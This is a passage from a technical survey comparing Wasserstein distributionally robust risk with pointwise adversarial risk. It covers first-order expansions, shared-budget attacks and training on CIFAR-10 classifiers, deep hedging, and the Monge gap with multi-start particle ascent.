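Results for two of the other CIFAR-10 models suggest that a classifier with a lower pointwise adversarial risk can have a higher DRO risk. Both models are wide residual networks with about 93% accuracy on unperturbed images. At $p = \infty$, the strongest attack reduced accuracy to 70.84% for Wang and colleagues' model and 65.84% for Xu and colleagues' model. The order reversed at $p = 2$, where Wang's model had 38.32% accuracy and Xu's had 40.76%. At $p = 1$, the accuracies were 24.87% for Wang's model and 27.69% for Xu's.

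## The size of the gap when perturbations are small

The experiments of Le and colleagues imply gaps of tens of percentage points between the DRO error and the pointwise error at the radii that image benchmarks normally use. For a continuous loss, the gap shrinks with the radius because both risks approach the ordinary risk as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero. But if the loss is smooth, the gap and the increase in risk that perturbations cause generally both shrink in proportion to $\varepsilon$. Adversarial training can therefore miss the same share of that increase however small the perturbations are. This share depends on how much the steepness of the loss varies between data points.

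As before, the model and labels stay fixed, and $\nabla \ell$ is the gradient with respect to the input.

### A first-order expansion

The dual norm $\|g\|_*$ of a gradient $g$ is the largest value of $\langle g, v \rangle$ over all moves $v$ of length 1. It measures how fast the loss rises per unit of distance in the steepest direction. For Euclidean distance it is the ordinary length of $g$, and for the largest-change distance it is the sum of the absolute entries. We can average this steepness over the data in different ways:

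$$G_q = \Big(\mathbb{E}_P\big[\|\nabla \ell(Z)\|_*^q\big]\Big)^{1/q}.$$

$G_1$ is the mean steepness and $G_2$ is the root mean square, which gives more weight to steep points.

García Trillos and García Trillos (2021), in *On the Regularized Risk of Distributionally Robust Learning over Deep Neural Networks*, proved that for $p$ between 2 and $\infty$ and a loss with bounded second derivatives,

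$$\text{DRO risk} = \mathbb{E}_P[\ell(Z)] + \varepsilon\, G_q + O(\varepsilon^2), \qquad \frac1p + \frac1q = 1.$$

The proof starts from any coupling of $Z$ and $Z'$ whose average cost is within the budget. Bounded second derivatives make the gradient Lipschitz with constant $L$, so the loss at $Z'$ differs from its linear approximation at $Z$ by at most $\tfrac{L}{2}\|Z' - Z\|^2$. Because $p \ge 2$, the mean squared distance between $Z$ and $Z'$ is at most $(\mathbb{E}\|Z'-Z\|^p)^{2/p} \le \varepsilon^2$. The average error of the linear approximation is therefore at most $L\varepsilon^2/2$.

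The linear term remains. By the definition of the dual norm and then Hölder's inequality,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\langle \nabla \ell(Z), Z' - Z\rangle\big] \le \mathbb{E}\big[\|\nabla \ell(Z)\|_*\, \|Z' - Z\|\big] \le G_q\, \big(\mathbb{E}\|Z'-Z\|^p\big)^{1/p} \le \varepsilon\, G_q.$$

The DRO risk is therefore at most the ordinary risk plus $\varepsilon G_q + L\varepsilon^2/2$. To prove the matching lower bound, we need a distribution for which both inequalities hold with equality, and we can construct one using a map.

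If the same $L$ works for every model, the same error bound holds for every model, so a model that minimises the ordinary risk plus $\varepsilon G_q$ has a DRO risk within order $\varepsilon^2$ of the best possible. *Principled Learning Method for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization with Local Perturbations* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2020) assumes less smoothness. It allows the gradient to change between two points by up to a constant times the $k$-th power of the distance between them, with $0 < k \le 1$, and obtains an error of order $\varepsilon^{1+k}$ when $p$ is finite and exceeds $1 + k$. The theorem also assumes that the inputs are bounded and that the average steepness stays above a positive constant.

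### Longer moves where the loss is steeper

Let $h(g)$ be the direction of steepest ascent, which is $g/\|g\|_2$ for Euclidean distance and $\operatorname{sign}(g)$ for the largest-change distance. The map that attains the first-order term is

$$T(z) = z + \varepsilon \left(\frac{\|\nabla \ell(z)\|_*}{G_q}\right)^{q-1} h(\nabla \ell(z)).$$

Its average transport cost equals $\varepsilon^p$, because $(q-1)p = q$. The linear term equals $\varepsilon G_q$, so the expected loss under the pushforward is at least the ordinary risk plus $\varepsilon G_q - L\varepsilon^2/2$. The two bounds place the DRO risk within $L\varepsilon^2/2$ of the expansion. They also limit the splitting gap to $L\varepsilon^2$, even for a small data set.

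The order $p$ controls how much the distance moved varies between points. At $p = 2$, each point moves a distance proportional to the steepness of the loss there. As $p$ grows, the distances become more equal, and at $p = \infty$ every point with a nonzero gradient moves by $\varepsilon$. If distance is also measured as the largest change in any coordinate, the map becomes $z + \varepsilon \operatorname{sign}(\nabla \ell(z))$, which is the fast gradient sign method.

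For the quadratic loss $z^2/2$ with $p = 2$, the first-order map is $(1 + \varepsilon/\sqrt m)z$, where $m = \mathbb{E}_P[Z^2]$. This is also the exact worst-case map. The first-order expansion of the risk is $m/2 + \varepsilon\sqrt m$, which is $\varepsilon^2/2$ less than the exact DRO risk.

Training can also minimise the ordinary risk plus $\varepsilon G_q$ directly, without perturbing the data. García Trillos and García Trillos point out that for $p = \infty$ this objective is linear in the data distribution, so a random batch gives an unbiased estimate of it. For finite $p$, the penalty is a root of an average over the whole data set, so the contribution of one example depends on the gradients of all the others, much as the examples in the DRO problem share one perturbation budget.

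### The gap to the pointwise adversarial risk

The pointwise adversarial risk is the DRO risk for $p = \infty$, so its expansion has $G_1$ in place of $G_q$. Subtracting one from the other gives

$$\text{DRO risk} - \text{pointwise adversarial risk} = \varepsilon\,(G_q - G_1) + O(\varepsilon^2),$$

where the last term is at most $L\varepsilon^2$ in size. For finite $p$, $G_q$ exceeds $G_1$ unless the loss is equally steep at almost every data point. Only in that case does the gap vanish to first order. At $p = 2$ the ratio $G_2/G_1$ is $\sqrt{1 + c^2}$, where $c$ is the standard deviation of the steepness divided by its mean.

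Suppose the steepness is 0.1 at 90% of the data points and 5 at the other 10%.

| $p$ | $G_q$ | Move at flat points | Move at steep points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.58 | $0.06\varepsilon$ | $3.16\varepsilon$ |
| 4 | 0.92 | $0.48\varepsilon$ | $1.76\varepsilon$ |
| ∞ | 0.59 | $\varepsilon$ | $\varepsilon$ |

At $p = 2$, the worst-case distribution uses nearly the whole budget on a tenth of the data. The first-order increase in the pointwise adversarial risk is only $0.59/1.58$, or 37%, of the increase in the DRO risk, and reducing $\varepsilon$ doesn't change this percentage.

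Gradients this uneven are plausible for a classifier. In a linear model with two classes and cross-entropy loss, the steepness at a data point is $(1 - \pi)\|w\|_*$, where $w$ is the weight vector and $\pi$ is the model's probability for the correct class. With $\|w\|_* = 5$, the example corresponds to a model that gives the correct class a probability of 98% on nine tenths of the data and almost zero on the rest.

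The bound of Piat and colleagues, a constant times $\varepsilon$, is correct for a Lipschitz loss, but it doesn't show that the pointwise adversarial risk is a close approximation. The ordinary risk, which standard training on unperturbed data minimises, satisfies the same kind of bound with a different constant. In the example at $p = 2$, the ordinary risk falls short of the DRO risk by about $1.58\varepsilon$ and the pointwise adversarial risk by about $0.99\varepsilon$. Adversarial training is therefore closer, but its error is of the same order.

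The conditions that Piat and colleagues state for their bound also seem too general to us. They allow any loss whose change over a distance $t$ is at most some increasing function of $t$ that is zero at $t = 0$, which includes the loss $\min(\sqrt{|z|}, 1)$. Suppose the data points are 0 and 10, and the $W_1$ ball has a small radius $\varepsilon$. In the worst-case distribution, the first point can move by $2\varepsilon$ if the second stays still, so the gap is at least $(\sqrt{2\varepsilon} - \sqrt{\varepsilon})/2$, or about $0.21\sqrt\varepsilon$. This exceeds any fixed multiple of $\varepsilon$ once $\varepsilon$ is small enough.

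### Linear regression at every radius

For linear regression with squared error, we can compute both risks exactly for any $\varepsilon$. Let $r = y - \beta^\top x$ be the residual of a data point, and let only the inputs move. Moving an input by a distance $t$ can change the prediction by up to $t\|\beta\|_*$ in either direction, so the largest squared error within that distance is $(|r| + t\|\beta\|_*)^2$. The pointwise adversarial risk is therefore $\mathbb{E}(|r| + \varepsilon\|\beta\|_*)^2$.

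For a $W_2$ ball, the distance $t$ can vary between points, and even between parts of one point's mass, as long as $\mathbb{E}[t^2] \le \varepsilon^2$. Expanding the square and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big(|r| + t\|\beta\|_*\big)^2 = \mathbb{E}[r^2] + 2\|\beta\|_*\mathbb{E}[|r|\,t] + \|\beta\|_*^2\,\mathbb{E}[t^2] \le \Big(\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[r^2]} + \varepsilon\|\beta\|_*\Big)^2.$$

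Equality holds when $t = \varepsilon|r|/\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[r^2]}$, so the right-hand side is the DRO risk and a map attains it. The gap is

$$2\varepsilon\|\beta\|_*\Big(\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[r^2]} - \mathbb{E}|r|\Big).$$

The steepness of the squared error at a data point is $2|r|\,\|\beta\|_*$. The second-order terms of the two risks are both $\varepsilon^2\|\beta\|_*^2$ and cancel, so the gap between the risks is exactly $\varepsilon(G_2 - G_1)$.

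For two equally weighted points with residuals 0 and 2, and $\varepsilon\|\beta\|_* = 1$, the ordinary risk is 2, the pointwise adversarial risk is $(1 + 9)/2 = 5$, and the DRO risk is $(\sqrt2 + 1)^2 = 5.83$. In the $W_2$ worst case, the point with residual 0 doesn't move, and the other moves $\sqrt2$ times as far as the pointwise limit allows. Less extreme residuals give a smaller gap. If they follow a normal distribution with mean zero, $\mathbb{E}|r|$ is 80% of $\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[r^2]}$, so the first-order increase in the pointwise risk is 80% of that in the DRO risk.

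Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro (2026), in *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training*, extended this comparison to every $p$ from 2 to $\infty$. They proved that the DRO risk around $n$ data points is

$$\sup_{t_i \ge 0}\; \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n \big(|r_i| + t_i\|\beta\|_*\big)^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n t_i^p \le \varepsilon^p.$$

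This is adversarial training with a separate radius for each example and a shared limit on the radii. There is no splitting gap at any radius or sample size. For the residuals 0 and 2, the value at $p = 4$ is 5.21, between the values at $p = 2$ and $p = \infty$. For $p$ below 2, the DRO risk is infinite if inputs are unbounded and $\beta$ is not zero. This is because moving a share $\varepsilon^p/R^p$ of the mass by a distance $R$ stays within the budget and adds roughly $\varepsilon^p R^{2-p}\|\beta\|_*^2$ to the loss, and this amount grows without limit as $R$ increases.

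Two different objectives can still lead to similar models. Stefansson and colleagues studied data from a linear model with Gaussian noise and measured the average squared difference between the fitted and true predictions on the training inputs. With a radius that shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, up to a factor that depends on the number of inputs, they bounded this error by a constant times $1/\sqrt n$ for every $p$ from 2 to $\infty$. If few coefficients are nonzero and the inputs are not too strongly correlated, the bound improves to order $1/n$, again for every $p$. Setting the radius doesn't require knowing the noise level. In simulations with $p$ equal to 2, 3, 6 and $\infty$, the errors fell at the predicted rates. These are upper bounds, and Stefansson and colleagues leave open whether the choice of $p$ makes a large difference in some problems.

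The choice of $p$ does affect the model when the radius is very large or very small. When the radius is large enough, the best model sets $\beta = 0$ and ignores the inputs. The threshold is inversely proportional to $(\tfrac1n\sum_i |y_i|^q)^{1/q}$, so it is lower at $p = 2$ than at $p = \infty$. If the outcomes follow a normal distribution with mean zero, it is about 20% lower. A model with more coefficients than data points can fit the data exactly, and when the radius is small enough, the exact fit with the smallest $\|\beta\|_*$ is optimal. The range of radii over which it stays optimal is at least as wide at $p = 2$ as at any higher $p$. This makes sense because moving away from an exact fit raises the root mean square residual, which matters at $p = 2$, at least as much as the mean absolute residual, which matters at $p = \infty$.

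### Attacks that share a budget

The first-order map can be used to attack a whole data set. *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* (Bai, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) applies the map in small steps, recomputing the gradients and $G_q$ each time. If a step takes the average transport cost over the budget, a projection scales all displacements by a common factor to bring it back to the budget. Le and colleagues later tested this method, the Wasserstein gradient attack. For $p = \infty$ it is the same as ordinary projected gradient descent.

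Cross-entropy is a poor loss for an attack that aims to lower accuracy with a budget shared across images. It is steepest on images that the model already misclassifies, so the attack uses much of its budget on images where it can't lower accuracy further. Bai and colleagues replace cross-entropy with a loss based on the difference between the score of the correct class and the highest score among the other classes, divided by the difference between the highest and third-highest scores overall. They set this loss to zero for misclassified images, so the attack leaves those images unchanged. A pointwise attack has less need for this change, because each image has its own budget and perturbing a misclassified image doesn't reduce the budget for the others.

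The experiments tested leading CIFAR-10 classifiers from RobustBench, with 50 steps per attack. The figures are average accuracies, with a radius of 8/255 for the largest-change distance and 1/2 for the Euclidean distance.

| Attack | Largest change | Euclidean |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack, pointwise limit | 57.66% | 75.78% |
| $W_2$ budget, cross-entropy | 61.32% | 74.62% |
| $W_2$ budget, score difference | 79.00% | 78.69% |
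| $W_2$ budget, score difference, zero if misclassified | 45.46% | 61.69% |

A perfect search would do at least as well with the shared budget as with the pointwise limit. In three of the four results with the first two losses, the actual search did worse with the shared budget, so those attacks had large search gaps. With the third loss, the shared budget lowered accuracy by 12 to 14 percentage points more than the pointwise limit did. Even these results understate the DRO error, because Le and colleagues found much stronger attacks at the same budget.

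Bai and colleagues also use the expansion to estimate accuracy without running an attack. If misclassified images have a higher average loss than correctly classified ones, a fall in accuracy should raise the average loss in proportion. Dividing the predicted rise $\varepsilon G_q$ by the difference between the two averages gives an approximate upper limit on the fall, and so a lower limit on accuracy. For 100 images and a common wide residual network, this and a related estimate took 0.55 seconds, while AutoAttack took 401 seconds. But an image just beyond the decision boundary has almost the same loss as one just before it, so accuracy can fall with hardly any rise in the loss. The theorem excludes this by assuming that an attack barely changes the distribution of inputs within either group, which seems to us a strong assumption. At a radius of 8/255, the supposed lower limit was higher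 than the accuracy AutoAttack found for some networks.

### Training with a shared budget

Training against such attacks is harder than ordinary adversarial training because the move for one image depends on $G_q$, and $G_q$ depends on all the images and changes with every model update. Bai, He and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*, approximate it from a random 10% of the training set before each update. They then give each batch its own radius,

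$$\varepsilon_B = \varepsilon\, \frac{G_2(B)}{G_2},$$

where $G_2(B)$ is the value for that batch. Batches with steeper losses get a larger radius. If the model stayed fixed, the batch budgets would add up to the right total over the whole training set.

They used this method to fine-tune five CIFAR-10 networks that others had trained for pointwise robustness. Fine-tuning took up to 20 epochs on 40,000 images, with $\varepsilon = 8/255$ for the largest change. The attack used the score-based loss. The model update used cross-entropy on the original images plus a term that keeps predictions on the original and perturbed images close.

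| Original network | Unperturbed | Pointwise attack | $W_2$ attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 84.92 → 83.71 | 57.05 → 59.99 | 42.99 → 50.53 |
| Chen and Lee, 2024 | 86.54 → 85.44 | 60.14 → 62.12 | 43.76 → 53.42 |
| Gowal and colleagues, 2020 | 89.48 → 85.93 | 66.44 → 63.39 | 50.99 → 52.14 |
| Cui and colleagues, 2023 | 92.16 → 88.88 | 70.92 → 68.71 | 53.16 → 58.02 |
| Wang and colleagues, 2023 | 92.44 → 91.45 | 70.62 → 69.19 | 52.14 → 55.93 |

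The difference between pointwise and $W_2$ accuracy narrowed by 4 to 8 percentage points in every network. Three networks that had originally trained on large amounts of additional data, which the fine-tuning didn't use, lost some pointwise robustness. These results are the best of several configurations for each network, and the test attack was a 20-step version of the one used in training. A stronger attack might show smaller improvements.

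He, Sutter and Gonon (2025), in *Distributional Adversarial Attacks and Training in Deep Hedging*, applied the same approach in finance. A bank that has sold an option can reduce its risk by trading the underlying asset, and in deep hedging a neural network decides how much of the asset to hold on each date. Each data point is a whole price path, and the distance between two paths is the largest difference between their prices on any date. Their attack represents each perturbation as a direction multiplied by a size and updates the two separately. At large radii, it usually raised the loss more than the version that updates whole paths.

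In experiments by He and colleagues, training on perturbed paths helped most when data were scarce. They trained on paths from the Heston model, in which volatility varies randomly, and tested on a million new paths from the same model. With 5,000 training paths, the average hedging loss was 2.86 when they perturbed both prices and volatility, compared with 6.21 for ordinary training. With 100,000 paths, both methods reached about 1.95. They also trained on simulations based on historical prices of five large companies and tested on actual prices from March 2020. Adversarial training improved the result for all five companies when the simulations used one fixed set of parameters, but for only three when the simulations covered a range of parameters, and it slightly worsened the other two. The market test is weak evidence because it used one price path per company. All these comparisons are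 with training on unperturbed paths, so they don't show how much of the benefit comes from sharing the budget.

### Where the expansion fails

The expansion doesn't work for the 0-1 loss. The gradient of this loss is zero everywhere except at the decision boundary, where it doesn't exist, so the expansion would predict that small perturbations cause no errors. Suppose that the distances of correctly classified points from the boundary have a density of 1 near zero. A limit of $\varepsilon$ on each point then adds $\varepsilon$ to the error. With a $W_2$ budget, the worst case moves every point within some distance $s$ to the boundary, which uses $s^3/3$ of the budget $\varepsilon^2$. The error rises by $s = (3\varepsilon^2)^{1/3}$, or about $1.44\,\varepsilon^{2/3}$. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$ that is 0.067, nearly seven times the pointwise increase, and the ratio grows as the radius shrinks.

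Bai and colleagues' reported accuracies for individual networks fit this pattern. At a radius of 8/255, a network by Chen and colleagues lost 34.5 percentage points of accuracy under a pointwise attack and 56.4 under a $W_2$ attack, a ratio of 1.6. At 2/255, the losses were 6.4 and 18.6 points, a ratio of 2.9. For a network by Gowal and colleagues, the ratio rose from 1.3 to 2.1. The formula predicts that dividing the radius by four multiplies the ratio by 1.6, and the actual factors were 1.8 and 1.6 for the two networks. The agreement is only rough because the pointwise attacks differed between the two radii.

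Kinks in the loss cause a milder problem. Networks with ReLU activations have no bounded second derivatives, so the error term need not be of order $\varepsilon^2$. Bai and colleagues require only a Lipschitz loss with gradients at the data points, but their error term is $o(\varepsilon)$, so it becomes negligible relative to $\varepsilon$ at some unspecified radius. For a single data point at 0 and the loss $\max(0, z - a)$ with a small $a > 0$, the gradient at 0 is zero, so the expansion predicts no increase. The $W_2$ worst case moves part of the mass to $2a$, and the DRO risk is $\varepsilon^2/(4a)$ for $\varepsilon$ up to $2a$. The error is of second order, but its constant grows without limit as the kink approaches the data point. A perturbation of ordinary size can cross many such kinks in a large ReLU network.

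For $p = 1$, the budget limits the average distance but not the average squared distance, so the error of the linear approximation can be as large as the first-order term. In the earlier example with a data point at 0, unbounded inputs and the loss $\max(0, z - 1)$, the gradient at the data point is zero, but the DRO risk is $\varepsilon$.

Limits on the inputs can also make the first-order term too large. Applying the map may require making a black pixel darker, which is impossible, and many images contain large areas of exactly black or white pixels.

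Even for a smooth loss, the expansion becomes less accurate as the radius grows. If it were exact, the ratio of the loss increase to the radius would be constant. This ratio was far from constant when He and colleagues attacked an ordinary hedging network by perturbing only prices.

| Radius | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in loss | 0.036 | 0.208 | 0.519 | 2.649 | 6.147 |
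| Increase divided by radius | 3.6 | 4.2 | 5.2 | 8.8 | 12.3 |

Extrapolating from the smallest radius gives 70% of the increase at a radius of 0.1 and 29% at 0.5. Bai and colleagues found that the standard radius of 8/255 was outside the linear range for most image classifiers.

The next term of the expansion depends on the curvature of the loss. For Euclidean distance and $p = \infty$, García Trillos and García Trillos find that this term is $\varepsilon^2/2$ times the average second derivative along the gradient direction. If the gradients are very small compared with $\varepsilon$, the largest positive curvature in any direction matters instead. The gradient at the starting point then no longer identifies the best direction, so a single first-order step can go the wrong way.

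## Where gradient ascent fails when perturbations are large

When perturbations are large enough for curvature to matter, an attack has to take many gradient steps. These steps increase the objective but may not reach its global maximum. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues describe a dilemma for the penalised problem. A penalty strong enough to remove the local maxima keeps every perturbation tiny. A weaker penalty allows larger perturbations but leaves many local maxima, and each example moves to one near its starting point. To address this, they let the examples in a batch share the points they reach.

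The model is again fixed and distances are Euclidean. The search gap of a map is the penalised risk minus the value the map achieves.

### A penalty that is too strong or too weak

Let $L_0$ be the Lipschitz constant of the loss and $L$ that of its gradient. The first-order condition for a penalised worst case implies that the ascent can stop only within $L_0/(2\lambda)$ of the data point. The condition $\lambda > L/2$ guarantees a single maximum, but it also limits this distance to less than $L_0/L$, which is short if the gradient changes quickly.

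The loss $\ell(z) = 3z + \sin(10z)$ rises steadily with ripples, and we start from a data point at 0. Here $L = 100$, so the penalty $\lambda$ must exceed 50 to make the penalised loss strongly concave. At $\lambda = 51$ the best destination is 0.09, where the loss is 1.06. At $\lambda = 1$ the best destination is 1.42, where the loss is 5.25, but small gradient steps from 0 stop at the first ripple, at 0.18, where the loss is 1.52. The penalised value is 1.48 at 0.18 and 3.24 at 1.42, a search gap of 1.76.

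For neural networks, the required penalty may be enormous. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues cite upper bounds on $L_0$ of around $10^6$ for AlexNet, an early image classifier, and expect $L$ to be at least as hard to bound. The true constant may be smaller, but nobody can verify the condition without a tighter bound. Sinha and colleagues promise guarantees only for small to moderate amounts of robustness, a limitation that Cheng and colleagues also pointed out in 2025. Cheng and colleagues' method converges for any penalty, but it may converge only to a local solution when the penalty is weak.

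The evidence is mixed on how much gradient ascent loses by stopping at a local maximum. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues ran projected gradient descent from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. They found many local maxima, far apart but with very similar losses, and concluded that gradient methods would rarely find anything much better. Later tests found that restarts do help. In *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019), an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had 57.2% accuracy under a 100-step attack with one start and 52.9% with 1,000 starts, although the second figure comes from a subset of 1,000 images. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that three random starts raised attack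 success on all four image data sets it used. All these attacks had a small fixed radius. A larger region can contain more varied maxima, so we would expect the gap between a nearby maximum and the highest one to grow with the size of the perturbation.

### Cyclical monotonicity and the Monge gap

Nobody can check directly whether each destination is the best one, but we can check whether the destinations are at least in the right hands. A map is cyclically monotone if no reassignment of the perturbed points to the original points lowers the total squared distance. In a formula, for any points $z_1, \dots, z_k$ and any permutation $\sigma$ of their indices,

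$$\sum_{i=1}^k \|T(z_i) - z_i\|^2 \le \sum_{i=1}^k \|T(z_{\sigma(i)}) - z_i\|^2.$$

For two points, expanding the squares turns this into

$$\langle T(z_1) - T(z_2),\; z_1 - z_2 \rangle \ge 0.$$

On the real line, the condition means that the map never reverses the order of two points. In the plane, checking pairs is not enough. A rotation by 90 degrees passes every pairwise test, because the inner product is always zero. But if we rotate the corners of an equilateral triangle by 90 degrees around its centre, each corner is closer to the image of the previous corner than to its own. Matching each corner to that closer image reduces the total squared distance by 87%.

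Uscidda and Cuturi (2023), in *The Monge Gap*, introduced a measure of how far a map is from this ideal, as a way to train networks that transport one distribution to another. For squared distance, it is

$$\mathcal{M}_P(T) = \mathbb{E}_P\big[\|T(Z) - Z\|^2\big] - W_2^2(T_\#P, P).$$

The first term is the average squared distance that the map moves the data, and the second is the smallest average squared distance needed to produce the same distribution. The Monge gap is therefore never negative, and it is zero exactly when the map is cyclically monotone on the data. For $n$ equally weighted points, some permutation is an optimal transport plan, so the gap is the most that reassigning the perturbed points among the original points can reduce the average squared distance.

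The best map for the penalised problem is always cyclically monotone. By definition, $T^*(z_i)$ is the best destination for $z_i$, so it is at least as good as the destination of any other data point:

$$\ell(T^*(z_i)) - \lambda\|T^*(z_i) - z_i\|^2 \ge \ell(T^*(z_{\sigma(i)})) - \lambda\|T^*(z_{\sigma(i)}) - z_i\|^2.$$

When we sum over $i$, both sides contain the same losses in a different order, so the losses cancel. Dividing by $-\lambda$ reverses the inequality and leaves the definition of cyclical monotonicity. Unlike Brenier's theorem, this argument needs no density, and the loss can have any shape.

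A positive Monge gap also puts a lower bound on the search gap. The pushforward $T_\#P$ is one of the distributions over which the penalised risk takes its maximum, so

$$\text{penalised risk} \ge \mathbb{E}_P[\ell(T(Z))] - \lambda W_2^2(T_\#P, P).$$

The map's own value is $\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(T(Z))] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_P[\|T(Z) - Z\|^2]$. Subtracting it from both sides gives

$$\text{search gap} \ge \lambda\, \mathcal{M}_P(T).$$

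With labelled data, the losses cancel only if the permutation exchanges points within the same class. The best map is then cyclically monotone within each class, but not necessarily across classes. Suppose a classifier predicts class A for positive inputs and class B for negative ones, with an A point at 0.1 and a B point at $-0.1$. If the loss is $-x$ for class A and $x$ for class B, and $\lambda = 1$, the best map moves the A point to $-0.4$ and the B point to 0.4, reversing their order. A Monge gap that ignores labels would wrongly treat this crossing as unnecessary movement.

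The gap is hard to measure on a large data set because this requires solving a transport problem. Uscidda and Cuturi add an entropy term to make this faster, but their estimate then stays slightly positive even for an optimal map. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues use a related estimate and describe it as an upper bound on the true gap. The true gap is never negative, so one of their reported values, $-0.049$, cannot be an upper bound. We would therefore not draw strong conclusions from small differences between estimates.

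### Two points with the wrong end points

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues give an example in the plane in which gradient ascent violates cyclical monotonicity. The loss is the sum of two hills, both long in the horizontal direction and narrow in the vertical one:

$$\ell(z) = 200\, e^{-(z_x - 6)^2/64 - (z_y - 2)^2} + 500\, e^{-(z_x + 6)^2/64 - (z_y + 2)^2}.$$

The lower hill peaks at $(6, 2)$ and the higher one at $(-6, -2)$. The data points are $(-1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$, and the penalty is $\lambda = 3$. The first point is close to the ridge of the lower hill, so it climbs to the ridge and then moves right to about $(2.2, 2.0)$. The second climbs the higher hill and moves left to about $(-4.0, -2.0)$. The first point started to the left of the second and is now to its right, and the inner product in the pairwise test is $-4.32$.

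Swapping the end points reduces the total squared distance from 36.7 to 28.0. The Monge gap is half of this reduction, 4.32. The swap leaves the perturbed distribution unchanged, so the expected loss stays at 313.8, but the penalty falls by $3 \times 4.32 = 13.0$.

The swap recovers only a small part of the search gap, as we can see by calculating the penalised value of several maps.

| Map | $(-1, 1)$ goes to | $(1, -1)$ goes to | Monge gap | Penalised value | Search gap |
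|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | (−1, 1) | (1, −1) | 0 | 59.9 | 345.6 |
| Gradient ascent | (2.2, 2.0) | (−4.0, −2.0) | 4.32 | 258.8 | 146.6 |
| End points swapped | (−4.0, −2.0) | (2.2, 2.0) | 0 | 271.8 | 133.7 |
| Both on the higher hill | (−4.0, −2.0) | (−4.0, −2.0) | 0 | 403.6 | 1.9 |
| Best map | (−4.6, −2.0) | (−4.0, −2.0) | 0 | 405.5 | 0 |

The identity map, which leaves the data alone, has a Monge gap of zero because no reassignment can shorten moves of length zero. It also has by far the largest search gap, because it doesn't raise the loss at all. Gradient ascent has the only positive Monge gap in the table and still does much better than the identity. A positive Monge gap proves that a map is suboptimal, but a suboptimal map can also have a gap of zero if it reaches its destinations efficiently. Even for gradient ascent, the lower bound of 13.0 is less than a tenth of the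 true search gap, because the main error is that one point climbed towards the wrong local maximum.

In an experiment with a linear classifier on image features, Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues estimated a Monge gap of 0.003 for gradient ascent at $\lambda = 10$. If the estimate is accurate, the search gap is at least 0.03 in cross-entropy loss and could be far larger.

### Why the order never changes in one dimension

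Gradient ascent cannot produce such a crossing when the data are real numbers. In continuous time, two points that start at $z_1 < z_2$ would have to meet before they could change order. If they met, the slope of the loss would be the same for both, but each would be pulled back towards its own starting point. The second point's velocity would therefore exceed the first's by $2\lambda(z_2 - z_1) > 0$, and they would separate in their original order. In the plane, two points can pass each other at different heights without meeting, as in the example.

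With discrete steps, one point could jump over another. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues rule this out for step sizes $\eta \le 1/(L + 2\lambda)$. If $\delta_k$ is the distance from the lower to the higher point after $k$ steps, the Lipschitz condition on the gradient gives

$$\delta_{k+1} \ge \big(1 - \eta(L + 2\lambda)\big)\,\delta_k + 2\lambda\eta\,(z_2 - z_1).$$

The first term is not negative under the step-size condition, and the second is positive, so $\delta_k$ never becomes negative.

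Gradient ascent can preserve the order of the data points and still move them to poor destinations. In the example with the rippled loss, it is monotone but moves the point at 0 only to 0.18, when the best destination is 1.42. A second data point at 1.3 would help, because it lies on a much better ripple. Jumping from 0 to 1.3 gives a penalised value of 2.63, compared with zero for staying put, and gradient steps from 1.3 lead to 1.42.

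### Multi-start particle ascent

Multi-start particle ascent, the first of the two methods that Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues propose, applies this idea to a whole batch. An ordinary multi-start search runs several ascents for each example, from different starting points. Here each example runs only one ascent at a time, but it can take over a position that another example has found. Each perturbed point starts at its own data point, and the method then proceeds as follows:

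1. **Pool:** collect the current perturbed points of all $B$ examples.
2. **Reassign:** give each example the point in the pool with the highest loss minus penalty, measuring the penalty from that example's own data point. Several examples may choose the same point.
3. **Ascend:** take $K$ gradient steps from the chosen point, again with the penalty for the example's own data point.
4. **Repeat:** run these three operations for a fixed number of rounds, and finish with one more reassignment.

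In the example with two hills, the first pool contains only the original data. The point at $(-1, 1)$ has a loss of 34.3. Moving it to $(1, -1)$ gives a loss of 85.6 and a penalty of 24, for a net value of 61.6, so the method moves it there. The other point stays where it is. Both then climb the higher hill and reach the best map in the table after one round.

After the final reassignment, no example would do better with another example's destination. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues call this property assignment-stationarity. It implies cyclical monotonicity by the same proof as before, since that proof only compared each destination with those of the other data points. A cyclically monotone map may not be assignment-stationary, however. The swapped map in the table is cyclically monotone, but its second point would gain more than 260 by moving to the first point's destination. The method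 enforces both properties only within a batch, so two examples from different batches may still have the wrong destinations.

Sharing destinations can help even when the Monge gap is zero. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues tested this on a least-squares problem in which the adversary controls a single number. Gradient ascent is monotone in this problem, but training with multi-start ascent still gave a lower test loss under distribution shift when each method used 3,000 ascent steps.

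The method can also do worse than gradient ascent. Suppose an example starts with a penalised value of 1 at the foot of a peak of height 10, and the pool offers a point with value 2 on a hill of height 3. The first reassignment moves the example to the lower hill, away from the better peak. If each round began with ascent, the result would always be at least as good as that of ordinary gradient ascent run for as many steps as the first round contains. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues tried this order, but found that starting with reassignment consistently gave smaller search gaps. Starting with ascent also loses the large-batch guarantee described below.

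### When the method stops

If every ascent continues until it reaches a stationary point, the perturbed points stop changing after finitely many rounds. The theorem assumes that the gradient is Lipschitz, the step size is below $2/(L + 2\lambda)$, and the loss is real analytic in the input, meaning it equals its Taylor series near every point. Networks with sigmoid or GELU activations can satisfy the last condition, but ReLU networks do not.

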